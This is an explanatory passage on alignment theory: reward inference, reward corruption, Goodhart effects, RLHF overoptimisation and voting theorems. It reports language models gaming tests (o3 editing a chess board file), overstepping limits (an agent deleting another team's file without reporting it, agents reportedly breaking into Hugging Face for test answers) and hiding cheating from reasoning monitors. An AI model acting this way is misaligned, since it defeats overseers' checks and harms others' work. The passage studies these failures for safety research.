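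Later researchers made progress by stating their assumptions about the planner. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and three colleagues trained a neural network to model the planner and tried two assumptions. The first is that the machine already knows the person's reward function in some tasks, so it can learn the biases there and allow for them elsewhere. If Maya's employer had once paid her to find the lowest price and she still chose the sticker, the sticker's effect would be clear. The second is that the person is close to rational, so the network starts as an optimal planner and training adjusts it together with the estimated rewards. The paper refers explicitly to the impossibility result, because without such a starting point the network can't tell maximising a reward from minimising its negative.

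*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated biased people by altering the Bellman equation, the formula a perfect planner uses to weigh present against future reward. When a machine treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. With the right model of the bias, it learned more than it could have learned from a perfectly rational person. Maya's example shows how a bias could reveal more about what someone wants. A rational shopper buys the cheaper jar whether she cares about money a little or a lot, so her choice doesn't show how much she cares. If stickers tempt Maya only when the price difference is small, the price difference at which she starts to resist them does show it.

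*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the most common models of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). For each model, it identifies which reward functions remain indistinguishable and exactly how a person's behaviour can differ from the model before it leads to wrong conclusions. Researchers can use these conditions to compare assumptions about behaviour, but they still have to choose which to adopt.

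Even a good model of the planner leaves out values that people never get to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one. The paper proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, since many values serve others. For example, people who want to avoid pain will presumably want to avoid scorpions. This adds an assumption about how values fit together, as expected from the theorem.

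### What language models learn from text

GPT-4 learned what people want from a different source. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the model was well on the way to solving what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as people would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had illustrated the difficulty by imagining a wish-granting machine. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the machine throws her out of the building. The wish omitted nearly everything the person cared about, such as her survival.

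GPT-4 doesn't usually misread requests in this way. Barnett's main point is that anyone can ask the model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's, so a programmer could in principle use those answers as another system's measure of value. He didn't think this would make any AI care about the answers.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, even though the result applies to writing as well as other behaviour. Somebody who writes that theft is wrong could, with a suitable planner, have any values at all. But a language model only has to predict what people would say about Maya, not find the true pair of planner and reward function. Its training text is full of people attributing goals and mistakes to one another, and nearly all of them would say that the sticker fooled her. The shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann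 thought people must have show up often in how people talk, so a model can learn them by predicting text.

Developers who trust a model's attributions of what people want still have to assume that people are usually right about one another. They can't derive this assumption from behaviour, but it is a good one in everyday matters. Language models therefore work around the theorem without refuting it. This is quite close to what Armstrong and Mindermann recommended, except that they hoped to find a minimal set of explicit assumptions, and pretraining supplies a huge number of implicit ones.

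The workaround is only as good as human judgement. Suppose an AI infers, from the fact that people who try heroin tend to want more of it, that everyone else is making a mistake by abstaining. Almost everyone rejects this explanation, so a model trained on human writing will reject it too. People agree much less about whether somebody who spends four hours a day on social media is enjoying it or failing to stop. The model learns from their writing that they disagree, but an assistant that has to act still needs an assumption about which view is right.

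Barnett's critics made a different objection. As he summarises MIRI's position, the argument was never that an AI would fail to understand human values, only that getting it to care about them would be hard. Training tends to correct false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system can predict well while wanting the wrong things. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, not choosing the goal.

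Barnett replied with passages in which the same researchers had treated both tasks as hard. In 2016, for example, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett seems right that one of the two difficulties has shrunk. His critics are also right that a source of good moral answers isn't enough, since a programmer could always have asked a wise friend. People who have since taken Barnett's side answer that no friend could review every decision an AI makes, whereas a language model already contains the relevant concepts, so training can target them. Whether training can do this reliably is an open question. The theorem doesn't address it, because Armstrong and Mindermann asked how a machine could find out what people want, not whether it would act on the answer.

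### The model of human error inside RLHF

Developers use RLHF in addition to pretraining. The usual formula for fitting its reward model to people's comparisons is noisy rationality with β fixed at 1, which treats every rater as equally reliable on every question, with no systematic biases.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when this is badly wrong. They used a large set of questions covering 29 biases, and each question had a sound answer and a biased one. A well-known question of this type describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred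 the biased answer three times out of four. After training on these comparisons, a model's rate of sound answers fell from 42.4 percent to about 1.7 percent.

Other fixed values of β did no better. If raters prefer the biased answer with probability 3/4, the reward model fits best when that answer scores higher by ln(3)/β. Changing β changes the size of this difference, but the biased answer still scores higher.

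They then let β vary according to a second language model's judgement of whether the answer a rater preferred looked biased. If it did, β fell towards zero and the comparison had little influence on the reward model. The trained model now gave the sound answer 67.6 percent of the time. In effect, they used what one language model had learned about human error to correct the feedback given to another.

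The correction worked only for biases that the judge could recognise. On the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points over the version with fixed β. On the four that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, the gain was at most one point. For some biases the judge had the direction backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to decide when to reverse its verdict. Those labels are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the data did not determine which answer was the mistake and somebody had to decide. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only for biases that decades of psychological experiments have established.

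They don't cite Armstrong and Mindermann, though they do cite the 2019 paper on learned planners, which addressed the impossibility result directly. Other recent work also rejects the standard picture of the rater, without relying on the theorem. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a small model of training to explain sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Raters often prefer agreeable, confident answers to correct ones, and the AI's picture of its raters is too simple to represent what they value, so it can end up treating agreement as what earns reward. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to the reward function itself. It traces RLHF to an assumption borrowed from economics, that preferences adequately represent values. If that is wrong, even a perfect model of human error would recover only preferences.

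The theorem is still in use. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. This is part of the paper's case for studying what happens when an AI optimises an imperfect proxy, with RLHF as the current example.

The proof doesn't assume that the observed agent is human, so the theorem also applies to inferring what a language model wants from its behaviour. If a model is helpful in every test, its behaviour fits both a model that wants to help and one that wants something else but plans to appear helpful while anyone is testing it.

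Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that seeing how a person reaches a decision could help reveal what she wants. Their example is a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let her opponent Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The call is consistent with both of these opposite goals. Someone who could see how Alice made the decision would know whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low.

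Researchers can inspect every number inside a language model they have access to, but nobody can yet read a human brain that closely. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the method works only if the quantities in the procedure mean what their labels suggest. The numbers inside a neural network have no labels, so researchers have to establish what they mean before using the method.

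## Did theorems about faulty rewards predict how language models misbehave?

Nobody can infer a person's goals from their behaviour with certainty, so developers train on a proxy and accept that it will be wrong somewhere. Two of the nine negative results are about the consequences of such errors. Everitt and colleagues considered an agent that may receive false rewards, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered one whose goal leaves something out. Neither paper is about language models, but there are now plenty of examples of language models hacking their rewards to compare with the theorems.

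### The robot in the shower

A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always reads the maximum. Everitt and colleagues describe cases like this with two reward functions. The true reward is what the designers intend, and the observed reward is what the agent receives. A corruption function maps the true reward in each state to the observed one. It leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen but turns every reward into 1, the maximum, in the shower. The shower gives the same false reading on every visit, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would.

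Armstrong and Mindermann took their regret bound from the first theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which assumes that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. If worst-case regret is the largest regret an agent could suffer in any world it might be in, then for every agent:

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × (the highest worst-case regret of any agent)

The best possible agent is therefore at most twice as good as the worst. As with Maya's reversed preferences, the proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r but the observed rewards stay the same.

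Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI created such a mirror image by accident in 2019, while training GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty that kept the text natural. The team had instructed raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The reward signal the model received contained no evidence of the bug, because the model was scoring very well on it.

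Everitt and colleagues don't find their first theorem surprising, because the observed reward carries no information if there is no limit on how it can be corrupted. Their second theorem is more interesting because it gives the agent a much easier problem, in which only a few states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and most states have a decent true reward. An agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest reward. With 100 such states, two corrupt ones are enough to make it lose 99 percent of the reward it could have earned, because it goes to the state with the highest observed reward, and that state is corrupt. A more careful agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, can do just as badly. Picking one of the 100 states at random and staying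 there would earn at least half the maximum on average, which is roughly the idea behind quantilizers.

The agent has trouble because it learns about the shower only from a sensor in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if an agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can work out the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. When q is 1, three states are enough, because at most one gives a false reading and the other two agree on the true reward. If every state meets one of these conditions, the agent learns the whole true reward function in finite time, and its average regret falls to zero.

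They suggest several sources of decoupled feedback and consider two of them the safest: occasional careful evaluations by a person, and stories, from which a reader can learn that theft is wrong without stealing. In hindsight, learning from stories looks a lot like pretraining on human text. But voting among observations removes only errors that depend on where the agent is. If every rater likes flattery, every observation will contain the same error, and voting won't remove it.

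### Clicks and well-being

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent measures its proxy perfectly. But the proxy covers only some of the attributes people value, and limited resources force a trade-off between attributes. The agent keeps improving the proxy until it can't improve it further.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the owners of a website care equally about ad revenue A and the well-being of its community B, so the total value is A + B. Because users have limited attention, A² + B² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being isn't, so the owners tell the system to maximise A.

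| | Ad revenue A (the proxy) | Well-being B (omitted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.80 | 9.60 | 12.40 |
| | 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| Best point | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| | 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| | 9.60 | 2.80 | 12.40 |
| End | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

At the start, an extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by about 0.3 units. At the best point it reduces well-being by 1 unit, and when revenue reaches 9.6, by 3.4 units. Revenue, the proxy, rises throughout, so owners who look only at revenue see steady progress.

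Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This needn't be a disaster, and in the table the loss is modest because well-being can't fall below zero. The second theorem is that optimising the proxy will push total value below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every level of total value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

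Diminishing returns usually satisfy this condition. It fails if people accept one good as a substitute for another without limit. Suppose revenue (A) and well-being (B) were constrained by A + B ≤ 10, and the owners valued a unit of revenue as much as two units of well-being, however little well-being remained. The total value, 2A + B, would then keep rising as the system traded well-being for revenue. Few people have values like that, so the premise is reasonable.

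In practice, the more important premise is that the agent optimises one fixed proxy to the end. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing it can help. If the agent holds the omitted attributes constant, any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though this is hard to do when there are many such attributes and nobody has written them down. The person can also keep revising the proxy. In the example, the owners would check how much value each attribute adds for the resources it uses. Revenue is the better investment until A and B are equal, at which point they should stop or change the instruction.

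The guarantee for revision requires that the agent change the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and that it not waste resources. Without the second assumption, the agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny amount of revenue, and the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### Goodhart's law as a classification

Both theorems resemble Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four mechanisms that had shared the name. Applied to a model that scores written answers, they look like this:

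- **Regressional.** A high score is partly luck. If errors and true quality both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an answer that scores four points above average is really about two points above it.
- **Extremal.** A relationship breaks down outside the usual range. Answers of 300 words may be better than answers of 100, but answers of 30,000 words aren't better still.
- **Causal.** The proxy goes along with quality without producing it. Careful writers may cite more sources, but adding citations doesn't make a careless answer correct.
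- **Adversarial.** Somebody with a different aim learns how the scoring works and exploits it, as websites did when they stuffed their pages with search terms.

This is a taxonomy and proves nothing. It doesn't predict whether any of the four will happen in a given system, or how bad the result would be. But it has no premises that a new technology could make false, and it gives engineers four things to check when they see a strange result.

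### What OpenAI measured

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran into the problem in 2020, when they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Optimising against their learned reward model improved the summaries at first, but optimising much further made them worse. They published this about three months before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented their theorem at NeurIPS.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Gao and colleagues used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one's scores as the measure of the answers'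 true quality.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in true reward closely followed two formulas:

- best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)
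- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. Both constants are fitted to the data separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

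The true reward peaked higher with larger reward models. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That increase in samples raised the KL divergence only from about 6 to about 10, because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. The KL penalty that developers add to RLHF worked like stopping early and didn't improve the true reward available at a given KL divergence.

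The curve in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example also rises and then falls, but their theorem has no parameters like α and β and doesn't show where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak, though only for their own models and with a model in place of the human judge. They used Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms to interpret their curves. They didn't expect to see the adversarial mechanism, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models that were.

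### Which errors a penalty can contain

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Joar Skalse and colleagues, worked out more exactly which proxies are dangerous. It called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

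A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has a single direction of steepest improvement. Unless the proxy and the true reward share that direction, some change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Almost every real proxy is therefore hackable. But the theorem only shows that a harmful change exists, and training may never make it. If the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies exist.

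In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that whether the KL penalty protects the true reward depends on how rare huge errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if enormous values, though rare, are much more common than in a bell curve or an exponential distribution.

Suppose one answer in a trillion gets a score that is too high by a million points. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains 1,000 points of proxy reward on average. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02, so the penalty barely offsets the gain, and its answers are no better than before. When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can always gain proxy reward this way with little divergence. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, huge errors are so rare that exploiting them requires too much divergence, and loosening the penalty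 raises the true reward. Kwa and colleagues tested several open reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which is encouraging for ordinary RLHF.

It is less reassuring for agents that write code, where the reward is often pass or fail. Such a reward can't have heavy tails because it never exceeds 1, but its errors aren't independent of quality. A cheat that passes the tests gets the same reward as an honest solution, and on a hard task cheating may be the likelier way to pass.

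Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2024) turned a theorem into a training method in *Correlated Proxies*. They begin with a reference policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning, and suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that policy encounters. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

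Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. If r is 0.5 and the proxy has gained one standard deviation, the formula guarantees a real improvement only while χ² is below 1.33. χ² is far more sensitive than KL to behaviour that used to be extremely rare, and in the one-in-a-trillion example it is about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising χ² instead of KL, and this reduced reward hacking in four settings, including RLHF.

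A correlation found under ordinary behaviour may still mislead an agent that behaves very differently. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines proxies that give a small reward for being in a useful position, much as a person might come to value money for its own sake. Suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 100 but returns the agent to the beginning, where it spends about 10,000 steps before it gets another chance. An agent that keeps going for the goal averages about 0.01 per step. Now suppose the proxy also gives 5 per step for standing just outside the goal, because that position is valuable. The agent can then average 5 per step by standing there forever, without reaching the goal again.

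### Cheating in 2025 and 2026

Reward hacking became a routine problem for language models when developers began training them with reinforcement learning to solve long tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that developers began to encounter it as they used this training for work such as software development. The agents now had access to files, tests and timers, so they could alter the scoring itself.

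In a clear example, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 never won fairly but hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36 percent. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the file was part of the reward channel, and the model had found a way to corrupt it.

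Since then, researchers have built larger tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tasks with tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlaps with the training data. The safety company Gray Swan runs 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

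| Test | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *BAITBENCH*, August 2026 | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

One Claude Opus model never cheated in the first test, and its successor cheated in three quarters of its runs in the second. The tests differ too much for these rates to be a useful comparison of the two models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, advises against combining the rates because they depend on the task, the software around the model and what the judges count as cheating. On one family of *BAITBENCH* tasks, agents often read the answers to the test set, but the judges counted this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution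 used them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 games with planted loopholes, found that a model's cheating rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another.

Comparisons within a single family of models are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time in the first test, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, cheated 13.9 percent of the time. We would expect this difference if stronger optimisation of a faulty reward causes cheating, although *EvalSafetyGap* rightly calls the evidence only suggestive.

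Telling a model not to cheat has limited effect. Half of the *BAITBENCH* runs included an instruction to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalise, and it didn't reliably help. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. Yet reward hacking doesn't always appear when researchers want it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced less cheating than the team had expected. The team suspects that its Qwen 3 models, unlike the GPT-OSS models, don't easily carry the habit from one problem to the next.

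Newer AI systems have shown the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were incapable of. According to a December 2026 report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### A penalty on the written reasoning

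Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a plan to cheat often appears there. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers wrote in *CoT Monitoring* that the only general strategy against reward hacking so far was for people to watch the agents, which wouldn't scale. They proposed having another model read the reasoning instead. They also tried penalising reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their finding that agents penalised this way could quickly learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

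Google later did much the same thing by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. No released model came from the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

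Together, these figures suggest that silent hacking roughly quadrupled. Out of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end, of which about 46 were silent, while the number that the model did mention fell only from 89 to 80. This is an estimate, because the 26 percent refers to features that tend to accompany hacking, not to confirmed cases. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

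Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits this episode fairly well. The penalty measured what the language model wrote about shortcuts but not whether the writing was candid. A language model that cheated could therefore avoid the penalty only by giving up candour.

### Kind, size and timing

The theorems correctly predicted the kind of failure, but they weren't the first to do so. OpenAI had already published the boat race example in 2016, the same year Dario Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among the practical problems they expected from machine learning. The theorems explained a failure that people had seen and showed how general it was.

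The theorems didn't predict how often models would cheat, or when. Gray Swan's cheating rates run from 0.8 to 62.8 percent, and neither theorem applies any better to the models at one end than to those at the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is about what eventually happens to a fixed proxy, and the latest figures don't fit a forecast that stronger models must cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 percent of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Falling rates don't contradict the result, because developers keep repairing their rewards and tests, which is one of the ways the paper gives to escape it.

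Engineers mostly found the problem, and their remedies, by experiment. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty in 2019, well before anyone proved when it works. The rule against penalising written reasoning came from seeing the results of doing so. Theorists have made more use of the older results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for instance, cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell among the works that propose limiting how hard an AI optimises. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty is the best example of theory leading to a method. One of its inventors, Dragan, also co-wrote Google's account of the Gemini accident.

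Everitt and colleagues' proposed solution, decoupled feedback, may now be the most useful part of either paper. In 2020, Krakovna, Everitt and others developed it into a training method in which a person's approval applies to an action chosen separately from the one the agent takes, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with the feedback. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also provides decoupled feedback, as long as its score isn't used in the reward. If it is, the model learns to write whatever the monitor rates well, and the feedback is no longer decoupled.

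## Do voting theorems limit training on many people's feedback?

Theorems about faulty proxies assume that there is a true reward from which the proxy differs. But if the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers wanted different things from a chatbot, no single reward function describes what they all wanted. Economists and philosophers proved theorems about combining conflicting preferences long ago, and Peter Eckersley was among the first to ask what these mean for AI.

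### Arrow's theorem and the very large population

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from the early 1950s, began modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. It concerns rules that turn each person's ranking of some options into one ranking for the group. Arrow set five conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles, so a group that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
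- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Eckersley set this theorem aside, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences, and an AI system might be able to. He used population ethics instead, which asks which of two possible populations is better when they may differ in size. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius had proved several impossibility theorems in that field. The simplest one in Eckersley's paper has four conditions. Suppose that any welfare above 0 makes a life worth living, and that welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3 are only just above 0.

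1. Start with a very happy population, say a million people at welfare 100. Raise them to 101 and add a far larger group at 1. Adding lives worth living while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse.
2. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Raise everyone to 3. The population is the same size and everyone is better off, so this is better.
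4. At least one very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose the original million are such a population.

The first three conditions imply that the crowd at 3 is better than the original million, but the fourth implies that it is not. So no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all four.

Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from people doesn't help, because a neural network that gives each outcome one score still ranks them all. Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but he thought it irresponsible to build one into a machine while people disagree so much about which to accept.

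Eckersley preferred to make the objective uncertain, and he proved how much uncertainty the theorems require. If the AI may leave comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two of the four undecided, because any three would determine the fourth. If it gives each comparison a probability instead, at least one of the four conditions must have at least a 25 percent chance of being violated, because every complete ranking violates at least one condition and the four chances therefore add up to at least 100 percent. An undecided system still needs a way to choose what to do, and he found none of the options ideal, including asking a person, choosing at random and doing nothing.

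Few AI systems compare populations of different sizes. One that allocates fertility treatment might, but a chatbot that drafts emails doesn't. Eckersley expected similar conflicts among other goals, such as freedom and well-being, but didn't prove there were any. Arrow's theorem, which he had set aside, turned out to fit how companies train language models more closely.

### Three annotators and one reward model

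Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to leave a steady job and open a bakery. The chatbot could encourage her, warn her about the risks, or ask about her savings. Three annotators rank the answers:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Encourage | Warn | Ask |
| Ben | Warn | Ask | Encourage |
| Chloe | Ask | Encourage | Warn |

Two of the three annotators prefer Encourage to Warn, two prefer Warn to Ask, and two prefer Ask to Encourage. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent.

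A reward model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each answer a number and numbers always form a ranking. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard model, if it can give each answer any score, ranks answers by Borda count. It does so because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that orders options by the average share of comparisons they win. Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

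In the bakery example every answer wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model predicts an even split for each pair, although the true split is two to one. Reinforcement learning then doesn't favour any of the answers, and the chatbot keeps giving them in the same proportions as before.

The model does pick a winner if the groups differ in size. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) gives an example with the same pattern of rankings, held by 30, 45 and 25 percent of people. If those shares agree with Ana, Ben and Chloe respectively, Warn wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and gets the highest score, although 55 percent of people prefer Encourage to Warn.

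Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except independence. Suppose the three annotators also see a reworded copy of Ask, which they like exactly as much as the original. Counting ties as half a win, Warn now wins 5 of its 9 comparisons, each version of Ask wins 4.5, and Encourage wins 4. Warn has moved ahead of Encourage because it usually beats Ask and is now compared with two copies of it, even though no annotator's preference between Warn and Encourage has changed.

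This matters more for chatbots than for elections, because the candidates are answers sampled from a language model, which often words the same answer several ways. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though developers still have to decide how to measure similarity. According to the survey, many prominent deployments also take a majority vote of the annotators' labels before fitting the reward model. This results in a different voting rule, Copeland's, which scores each answer by how many rivals it beats. In the original example each answer beats one, so they tie again.

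### From Arrow to sharper results

Mishra used theorems of this kind to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He relied on Arrow's theorem and on a 1970 theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting at least two people each decide a private matter. In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have it go unread. If each decides only whether to read it himself, Prude declines and Lewd reads it, even though both would prefer that Prude read it.

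Mishra adapts this to two annotators and three statements about a political party, but his version doesn't produce the conflict because he changed one of the rankings. One statement now respects both annotators' rights without going against any preference they share. Sen's theorem is still true, but it falls far short of showing that alignment is impossible. Arrow's theorem likewise leaves many usable voting rules, though each breaks at least one of its conditions.

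Later researchers mostly took up Arrow's method of writing down what a fair rule should do and checking whether a given rule does it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found a failure that doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Borda count always respects a unanimous preference, but a real reward model can't score each answer independently, because it has to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and proved that the usual training can produce a model that ranks answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A.

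In Ge and colleagues' construction, everyone slightly prefers one answer to its near-copy, but the model scores the near-copy higher. The preferred answer has slightly less of a feature that the model has learned to reward from larger contrasts elsewhere, and training gives more weight to fitting those contrasts than to getting one small difference right. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that respects both unanimity and, where the model can represent it, a consistent majority ranking. They say their results are theoretical and weren't meant to outperform RLHF. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, presents an algorithm that violates both conditions less often than the standard method on synthetic and real data.

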